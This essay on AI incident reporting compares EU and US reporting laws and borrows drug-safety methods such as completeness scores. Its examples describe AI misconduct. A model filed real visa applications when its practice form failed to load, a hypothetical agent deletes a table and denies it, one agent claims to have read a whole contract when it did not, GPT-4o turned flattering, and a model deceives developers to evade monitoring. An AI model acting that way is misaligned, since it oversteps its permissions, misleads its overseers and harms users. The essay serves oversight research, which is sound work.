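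In late 2025, the European standards body ETSI chose the scheme as the basis for a standard on exchanging information about AI security incidents. The scheme does not yet cover agents, though Bieringer and colleagues began consulting another 20 experts in early 2026 about extending it. It also assumes an attacker, so it would not cover Fixit, which involves an agent and no attacker.

### What the laws require

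Laws on AI incidents require companies to report them and set a much higher threshold for reporting than the forms do. Their deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Guidance published in draft; probably little effect before December 2027 |
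| EU Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, if they sign | Serious incidents, including major cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | In force from 1 January 2027 |

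**Article 73** applies to AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
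- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm adds that industry has criticised many of these terms as vague. Hunton, another law firm, says the draft guidance lists "unexpected behaviors" as an example of a malfunction. The behavior must still lead to one of the listed harms.

The Act requires a report once the provider establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident, so the provider is the first to judge whether its own system was involved. Drug regulators avoided this for spontaneous reports by presuming a suspected causal link. The Act does limit how long this assessment can delay a report, because the deadlines in the table run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident.

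The European Commission published its draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025. The template has five sections, including administrative information and data about the system, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. The Commission's consultation notice on the draft, *AI Act* (2025), gave August 2026 as the start date for the rules. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since moved the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 73 will presumably have little practical effect until then. Companies that break the reporting rules could eventually face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins.

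**The Code of Practice** covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for the most capable ones. Article 55 of the Act requires their providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code gives them a way to show compliance. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* (act legal) notes that the Code is voluntary, but that a provider that signs it accepts duties throughout the model's life, including before release.

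A report under the Code should cover the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the dates of the incident. It should also analyze the root cause, including the inputs that contributed to the model's output. This makes it the closest of the four to a full case report. The provider first sends what it knows and must then follow up until the incident is resolved, as AI Frontiers explains in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. The Commission has also published a template for these reports, but the criteria for a serious incident remain partly unspecified, according to Tech Policy Press.

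**SB 53** applies to developers of frontier models, the models that take the most computing power to train. Under the statute, a report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident arose from the developer's internal use of the model. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. One category, closer to misbehavior in the sense used here, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

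**The RAISE Act** defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the act's definition of a catastrophic risk, which involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Critical safety incidents also include loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, if it injures or kills someone.

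The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one has, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). This resembles day zero in drug reporting, since a company cannot delay the deadline by postponing its conclusion. If there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert the police or another competent authority within 24 hours.

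New York opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million must register by 1 January. The duty to report incidents also applies to smaller frontier developers, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

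### Two incidents under these laws

The Hugging Face intrusion meets all four proposed criteria. But California officials said it did not reach the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU of the intrusion. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider it reportable there but warn that future incidents may not be.

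*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a less dramatic episode that came to light in October. Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Nobody processed them, and Anthropic itself told the government about the episode.

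This is also valid under the proposed criteria. The applications belong to identifiable runs, someone at Anthropic can answer questions about them, and the model submitted real forms when its task was to complete a practice one. If each application came from a separate run, there would be 20 linked cases. But none of the four rules in the table would clearly have required a report, since nobody was hurt and the State Department said its systems were never compromised.

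In response, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a senior defense official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the disclosure process. That process will need to define which incidents count and what event "immediately" is measured from.

### Forms and laws against the proposed criteria

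In the next table, "yes" means that the form or law has a place for the item, even if the item is optional. "Part" means that the form or law covers only some of the item, and "unclear" means that the answer may depend on the official form. The event column is "yes" only if the form or law has a place for both what the system did and what it went against. The entries for the two databases reflect their fields in 2024.

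| Form or law | Episode | Reporter | System | Event | Version | Context | Prompt | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Part | Part | Part | No | No | No | No |
| AIAAIC repository | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | No | Part | No | No |
| Agarwal and Nene's schema | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | No | No |
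| AI security incident scheme | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | Part | No |
| Article 73 (draft template) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | Part | Yes | No |
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | No | Part | No | No |
| RAISE Act | Unclear | Yes | Part | Part | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

FLARE-AI comes closest to the proposal. It gets "part" for the prompt because a reporter can attach the prompt as evidence but has no separate field for it. It gets "part" for context because it records the product and location but not the tools or permissions an agent had. The security scheme gets "part" for the prompt because it records the system prompt but has no field for what the user typed.

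### Which gaps matter

Some of the gaps in the table are harmless. A public form can leave the version optional if the company can look it up, and a report can be valid without the prompt or a rerun. Other gaps would prevent a reporting system from working.

**The laws require reports only after harm.** All ten cases from AISI's tests would probably fall below the reporting thresholds in California and New York, as the Hugging Face intrusion did in California. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Critics could reasonably object that this would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. An AI law could address this as the drug rules do, by requiring fast reports only for severe or flagged events and periodic totals for the rest.

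**Few forms ask what the system should have done.** Academic researchers suggested to Longpre and colleagues that the form should record the desired behavior as well as the problem. This would add only one question, and the proposed event criterion depends on the answer.

**The proposed criteria depend on companies keeping records.** They let a reporter give only a product name and a time, on the assumption that the company can supply the version, prompt and configuration later. A company that deletes its logs within days couldn't do this. GovAI recommends that the rules specify what data frontier developers must preserve. This would help investigators more than adding a version field to every public form.

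**The public will see little of what New York receives.** Bot Mutiny reports that incident reports under the RAISE Act are exempt from the state's public records law. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that the state office will publish an annual summary and that members of the public can also send it reports. Companies may well be more candid if their reports stay private, but outsiders will not be able to tell whether an incident in the news is already on file. The office could solve much of this by publishing each report's case number, dates and product and keeping the rest confidential.

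**Smaller and open models fall outside the frontier laws.** In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that this gap excludes some of the more worrying developments. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. No developer would have logs of such a worm, so reports from the people it affected might be the only source of information. A law could not easily make an anonymous programmer file a report, but a voluntary scheme can accept one from anybody.

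### How many fields to require

Longpre and colleagues heard opposite requests from the people who file reports and the people who receive them. Security researchers wanted a simple form and warned that too many required questions would discourage reports. Academics added that reporters cannot know the answers to some questions. For example, a user of a closed system cannot tell whether its training data or its system prompt caused a problem, so requiring an answer encourages guessing.

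To act on a report, developers wanted the version, access route and location, a way to find the session in their logs, and standard categories of harm so that software could, for example, send a privacy complaint to the privacy team. A report without these details may be delayed while someone asks the reporter for them, and the reporter may never answer.

Both sides have a good case. Recipients see every incomplete report and have to spend time on it, but they don't see the reports that people abandoned halfway down a long form. They are therefore likely to underestimate how many reports they lose by adding a required field. That number is unknown, since Longpre and colleagues leave the effect of their form on reporting rates to future research.

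FLARE-AI compromises by requiring few answers, showing only relevant questions and highlighting the optional ones that would help most. This seems right for reports from the public. The proposed criteria need about five answers: the product, when it happened, what the system did, what that went against, and something to show that the reporter exists. That is near the low end of the 12 forms, which require between 4 and 20 answers.

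Developers should have to answer more questions than volunteers, because they have the logs and will not abandon a legally required report over a tedious form. Current requirements are nearly the reverse. MITRE ATLAS requires 15 fields from anyone who volunteers a report, while SB 53 lists only four items for a developer reporting a critical incident in its own model.

A short first report makes sense when the deadline is 72 hours or less, since a long list of required fields would delay the warning. The developer should then have to supply the version, configuration, prompt and any rerun results in a follow-up, or explain each omission. The EU's Code already works roughly this way, with a quick initial report and later ones until the incident is resolved.

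## Judge how much a valid report can tell you

If a form requires five answers, many people will give only those five. Their reports will be valid, but an investigator will learn almost nothing from some of them about why the system misbehaved. Researchers have measured the same problem in drug safety.

### How vigiGrade works

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database of suspected side effects. Its completeness score, vigiGrade, measures how much of the information needed to assess a case is in a report. Every report starts at 1, and each missing item lowers the score by a percentage (Bergvall, Norén and Lindquist, 2013).

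| Missing item | Penalty | Multiply the score by |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the start of treatment to the event | 50% | 0.5 |
| Reason for the treatment, outcome, sex, age | 30% each | 0.7 each |
| Dose, country, reporter's occupation, type of report, free-text comments | 10% each | 0.9 each |

The score is C = (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − P₁₀), where Pᵢ is the penalty for item i, or zero if the report includes that item. A report that lacks all ten items scores 0.07. Three medically trained experts at the centre agreed on the penalties by considering how hard it would be to judge causality without each item. Multiplying the factors lets one important gap lower the score a great deal. Subtracting the penalties would have forced the centre to use smaller ones, since the ten add up to 220%.

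The Newtab report from earlier sections, for example, scores 0.57. The company does not know why the woman was taking the tablet (× 0.7) or what dose she took (× 0.9), and "in her sixties" is only an age group, which carries a reduced penalty (× 0.9). If the company rang the pharmacist back and learned what the tablet was for, the score would rise to 0.81.

When a report has several suspect drugs or several events, the centre scores each pair of drug and event and takes the average.

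The score measures how much information a report contains, whether or not that information implicates the drug. A report gets full credit for stating the timing even if the timing makes the drug an unlikely cause. Bergvall and colleagues left out dechallenge because they wanted only items that most reports could be expected to contain, and dechallenge is impossible after a vaccination.

### How complete drug reports are

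Bergvall and colleagues call a report "well documented" if it scores above 0.8, which means it can be missing at most two items, and only from the bottom row of the table. Of the 3.3 million reports that VigiBase received between January 2007 and January 2012, 13% met that standard, and the median score was 0.41.

Physicians documented 24% of their reports well, compared with 4% for consumers. But in Denmark and Norway, more than half of consumer reports were well documented. Denmark had an easy-to-use online form for patients that focused on the key facts. The countries that did best generally contacted reporters again when the first report was inadequate.

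A longer format did not by itself produce better-documented reports. Only 11% of reports in the E2B format were well documented, compared with 22% in the shorter format it replaced, although the figure was 29% for E2B reports entered through the WHO programme's own online tool. The share of well-documented reports had also fallen from about 25% before 1980. Bergvall and colleagues ask whether 15-day deadlines contributed to the decline, but did not test this. The possibility deserves attention in AI, where some laws allow 72 hours or less to report. A regulator could score the first report and the follow-up separately, so that nobody delays a warning to improve a score.

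More recent scores are no better. In *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026) give a median completeness score of 0.35 for VigiBase reports since 2015, excluding those about COVID-19 vaccines. Their average for the years before 2015 is also well below the one Bergvall and colleagues found, so the low median does not show a decline. They do not say how many reports were well documented, meaning that they scored above 0.8, but three quarters of the reports from 2025 scored 0.62 or less, so at most a quarter of that year's reports can have been. *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa* found that 11.3% of the country's reports from 2017 were well documented.

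A field can also be filled in without giving any useful information. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that the share of reports in the FDA's drug database with an entry for the reason for treatment rose from 68% before 2015 to 91% afterwards. But the share with the entry "Product used for unknown indication" also rose, from 16% to 34%, so much of the increase came from entries that gave no reason.

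Scores help find faults in a reporting system as well as in single reports. In 2011, the average score of American reports in VigiBase dropped from 0.45 to 0.30. The Uppsala centre found that the reports had the wrong code for the unit of age, so its software treated every patient's age as missing.

### What social media adds

Social media posts usually contain less information than formal reports, but they can reveal things that formal reports miss. *Descriptions of Adverse Drug Reactions Are Less Informative in Forums* compared online forums with the French national database and found that the forum posts had poorer descriptions but more unexpected reactions.

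WEB-RADR, probably the most cited study of social media in drug safety, advised against relying on social media for broad statistical searches at the expense of other work. *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 60 studies, considers that conclusion weakly supported because WEB-RADR mainly found side effects by matching strings of text, a very basic method even at the time. WEB-RADR also found some promise in neglected areas such as drug use during pregnancy.

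A program that counts posts mentioning a drug and a symptom does not establish that each post describes a real patient or comes from a first-hand reporter. The posts may point to a problem worth investigating without being valid cases.

In April 2025, social media exposed a serious problem with an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users complained that the model had become absurdly flattering, and some showed it endorsing conspiracy theories or encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not spotted the problem before releasing the update, and withdrew it about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, suspect that likes and reposts on Twitter helped by showing how many people had the same complaint.

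They contrast this with Reddit accounts from around the same time of people who developed "spiritual delusions" while using ChatGPT. National magazines covered those accounts, but OpenAI made no comparable public response. The delusions were probably harder to fix, so the type of platform may not explain the difference. Still, a funny screenshot spreads more widely than a long and painful story, and a reporting system should not depend on how entertaining a problem is.

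### A completeness score for AI reports

*Vigi4Eudra-score* adapts vigiGrade to EudraVigilance, the European Union's database. An AI version could work the same way with six items. **The penalties here are invented**, only to show how such a score would behave.

| Item | What counts as present | Penalty if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The prompt and the system's actions and replies | 50% |
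| Version | An identifier for one fixed model | 30% |
| Configuration | System prompt, tools, permissions and settings | 30%, or 10% if partly known |
| Timing | When the event happened, to within an hour | 10% |
| Outcome | Whether anyone repaired the damage | 10% |
| Reproduction | The result of a rerun, or the reason nobody can do one | 10% |

A missing transcript carries the largest penalty because it is hard to assess anything without one. Missing reproduction information carries a small penalty because most reporters cannot provide it, which is also why vigiGrade omits dechallenge. "Did not recur" earns as much credit as "recurred", and "unknown" counts as missing for every item. A report missing all six items would score 0.18.

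Suppose the engineer first phones the reporting centre and describes the incident from memory. She knows roughly when Fixit deleted the table and denied it, what the shop lost, and which permissions Fixit had. She has not sent the transcript (× 0.5), she does not know the version (× 0.7) or the rest of the configuration (× 0.9), and nobody has tried a rerun (× 0.9). Multiplying these factors gives each event a score of 0.28.

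She then sends the transcript. Fixit's maker supplies the version and most of the configuration but withholds the system prompt, and it reruns the deletion but not the denial. The deletion now scores 0.90 and the denial 0.81, for an average of 0.86. The case would count as well documented if the AI score used vigiGrade's threshold.

The result is less impressive under other weights:

| Weights | Before follow-up | Deletion after | Denial after | Average after |
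|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 30% for every missing item | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| As above, but 50% for reproduction and 30% for the transcript | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| As above, but a withheld system prompt means the configuration is missing | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Follow-up improves the score under all four sets of weights, but the case passes the threshold under only one. A receiver should not use such a score to certify a report or rank companies until someone has tested which items investigators need.

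The score could still help a clerk decide what to ask for next. Under the first set of weights, the transcript would double the engineer's initial score, while the version would raise it only to 0.41, so the clerk should ask for the transcript first.

A register can calculate the score only if its form has the right fields. *Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions* had to abandon vigiGrade because the databases it examined lacked essential variables. Many current AI forms would have the same problem because they have no field for reproduction, and some also have none for the version.

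### Why a count of cases is not a rate

Even a thousand well-documented cases would not show how often a system misbehaves. Calculating a rate requires a denominator, such as the number of tasks the system carried out, and a register contains only the tasks that somebody complained about.

The numerator is also unreliable, because most people do not report. *The Adverse Drug Reactions from Patient Reports in Social Media Project* quotes an estimate that, on average, no more than 5% of serious drug reactions reach the authorities. The share for AI misbehavior is unknown. Fifty reports of an agent deleting a user's files would mean 1,000 episodes if people reported 5% of them, but 10,000 if they reported 0.5%.

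People also report some kinds of event more readily than others. Among VigiBase reports that give a medical outcome, 10.5% involve a death, but Panajotovikj and Mestres warn that this greatly exaggerates how often reactions are fatal, because people are much less likely to report minor ones. Reporting habits also change over time. In the FDA's database, the share of events from the Americas classed as medication errors and similar problems rose from 1.4% before 2015 to 5.1% afterwards. Panajotovikj and Mestres think that greater attention to such errors and new coding practices may explain this better than a real increase. If an AI register introduces a code for "false account of its own work", the number of cases recorded under it will probably grow even if the models' behavior doesn't change.

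Comparisons between developers are especially risky, because some look much harder for misbehavior than others. In this invented example, developer A searches its logs and developer B waits for complaints:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases filed | 90 | 10 |
| Tasks carried out | 3 million | 1 million |
| Cases per million tasks | 30 | 10 |
| Share of episodes the developer finds | 60% | 10% |
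| Actual episodes per million tasks | 50 | 100 |

Developer A has nine times as many cases and three times as many per task, yet its system misbehaves half as often. A regulator could require both companies to disclose the number of tasks. The share of episodes each company finds is much harder to learn, because nobody has a list of the episodes that both the company and its users missed.

Drug regulators partly get around the missing denominator by comparing proportions. If 12 of Fixit's 60 cases (20%) involve a false account of its work, compared with 50 of 1,000 cases (5%) for all other products, the proportional reporting ratio is 4. Panajotovikj and Mestres treat a ratio as a signal if there are at least five reports and the lower end of its 95% interval is above 1. By that standard, the FDA's database contains 1.6 million signals, about a fifth of all its drug-event pairs, so a signal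 is only a reason to look further.

The ratio can also rise when Fixit improves. If its maker halved the number of other complaints and the number of false accounts stayed the same, the share of false accounts would rise to 33% and the ratio to nearly 7.

### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting as a way to learn more from reports taken together. People affected by a specific AI system describe their experiences of it, and an administrator combines the reports over time and acts if a worrying pattern emerges. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a government. Dai and colleagues know of no such public scheme in mainstream use for AI.

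Dai and colleagues argue that handling complaints one at a time wastes much of the information in them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academics have found troubling patterns by analysing the complaints together, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from this. The US vaccine database, VAERS, exists to find patterns, and analysis of its reports helped show that the raised risk of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination was concentrated in younger men.

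The mathematics comes from an earlier paper. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, do not try to recover the number of harmed users. They ask whether one group of users suffers more harm than average, which requires knowing only what share of all users belongs to the group. The relationship is:

relative risk = (group's share of reports ÷ group's share of users) ÷ relative reporting

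Relative reporting is the number of reports per harmful event in the group, divided by the same figure for all users. Nobody can observe it directly, so the administrator has to assume an upper limit.

Suppose 20% of Fixit's users work on Windows but send 35% of the reports, 1.75 times their share of users. If Windows users are at most 1.25 times as likely as the average user to report a problem they encounter, their risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average, and Fixit's maker has good reason to test it on Windows. But if they might be twice as likely to report, the lower limit falls to 0.875 times the average, and the excess of reports may mean only that Windows users report problems more readily.

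The same paper gives a formula for the actual rate of harm, but the formula needs further assumptions about how often people in the group report when they have been harmed and when they have not. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that reports alone cannot supply these rates. Their statistical test checks reports as they arrive, so the administrator need not wait for a study to end. On vaccine and mortgage data, the test found groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data that first revealed them.

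This is a sensible way to handle the missing denominator for comparisons within one product, where a moderate limit on reporting differences is believable. It does not work for comparisons between developers. In the example of developers A and B, one found six times as large a share of its episodes as the other, and a limit wide enough to allow for that would hide most real differences.

Minimum criteria would help such a scheme because the administrator needs to know that each report concerns the right product and a separate episode. The form would also need a few facts about the user that don't affect validity, such as the operating system.

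### Whether testing could replace case reports

A sceptic might say that regulators depend on case reports because they cannot keep giving a suspect drug to thousands of people to see who falls ill, whereas a developer can run its model thousands of times in a day. The developer knows how many runs it made, so it can calculate how often the model misbehaves. An outside tester can run the same test on a competitor's model. AISI could calculate percentages from its 122 runs, which it could not have done from a collection of complaints.

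This objection is largely correct for a known behavior. Once Fixit's maker knows that Fixit sometimes deletes the wrong table, the maker will learn more from a few hundred reruns than from a few hundred more complaints.

But a tester has to think of a situation before testing it. OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update and missed a fault that users noticed within days. Dai and colleagues attribute this partly to the variety of ways people use ChatGPT, which no developer can fully anticipate. However, that fault was widespread and easy to see, and OpenAI found out about it without any formal reporting scheme, so the example is weaker evidence that case reports would catch a rare or subtle fault.

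A developer could also search its logs for misbehavior without waiting for complaints. Anthropic's Clio, for example, groups conversations with its Claude models to find uses that nobody had predicted. But some failures are hard to see in a log. If an agent summarizes only the first half of a long contract but claims to have read all of it, the summary may look good to everyone except the user, who notices the omission. A user can also send her report to people outside the company, who can't see the developer's logs.

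A case report is a poor substitute for a test, but it is valuable because it helps testers decide what to try.

### Whether a low bar invites a flood of false reports

Anyone with a language model can produce thousands of plausible complaints in an afternoon, perhaps to embarrass a competitor. If a clerk needs ten minutes to check each report against the criteria, 10,000 fake ones would take about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. Drug regulators did not design their criteria with mass-produced fake reports in mind. Dai and colleagues take the danger seriously and mention "review bombing", in which crowds coordinate to post hostile reviews of a product.

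Asking for more information would be the wrong defence against fake reports, because a forger can invent a transcript, a version number and rerun results as easily as a one-line complaint, while an honest user may have none of them. For the same reason, a receiver should never use completeness as a test of honesty. A machine-written fake could get the maximum completeness score of 1, so a clerk who started with the most complete reports could read fakes before honest reports.

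The criteria already require a real person with first-hand knowledge and a particular episode, which are harder to fake in bulk. The receiver could send the claimed run numbers or times to the company in one batch and ask which match its logs. It should also ask some reporters for more evidence, because the company has an interest in finding no match. When many similar reports arrive together, the receiver can check a sample before spending time on the rest.

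It can also limit where it looks for reports. Under EMA's edition of E2D(R1), drug companies must regularly screen websites and apps they control, but they need not search the rest of the internet for side effects. Under the same rule, Fixit's maker would read what users send through the feedback button but not every post that mentions Fixit. Most "thumbs down" clicks would fail the event criterion because they come with no description of what the system did.

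An attacker could get past these checks by provoking real misbehavior. If someone jailbreaks a model 500 times and reports each one, all 500 reports may be valid, and they will match the logs. The receiver should link these reports, record them as planned testing, and exclude them from any count of complaints from ordinary use.

A sudden surge of honest reports can also distort a database. COVID-19 vaccines account for 58% of all reports in VAERS, and Panajotovikj and Mestres exclude those reports when they study trends and look for signals. An AI register could do the same with reports that follow a widely publicised incident.

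The scheme is weakest for open-weight models, because often nobody has logs to check a report against. The receiver would have to speak to the reporter or examine the files, and some false reports would get through. Nobody can predict how many, and Dai and colleagues think only running a real scheme will show how people behave. A new register should therefore begin with a trial period and publish how many reports it received, how many were valid and how many it could confirm.
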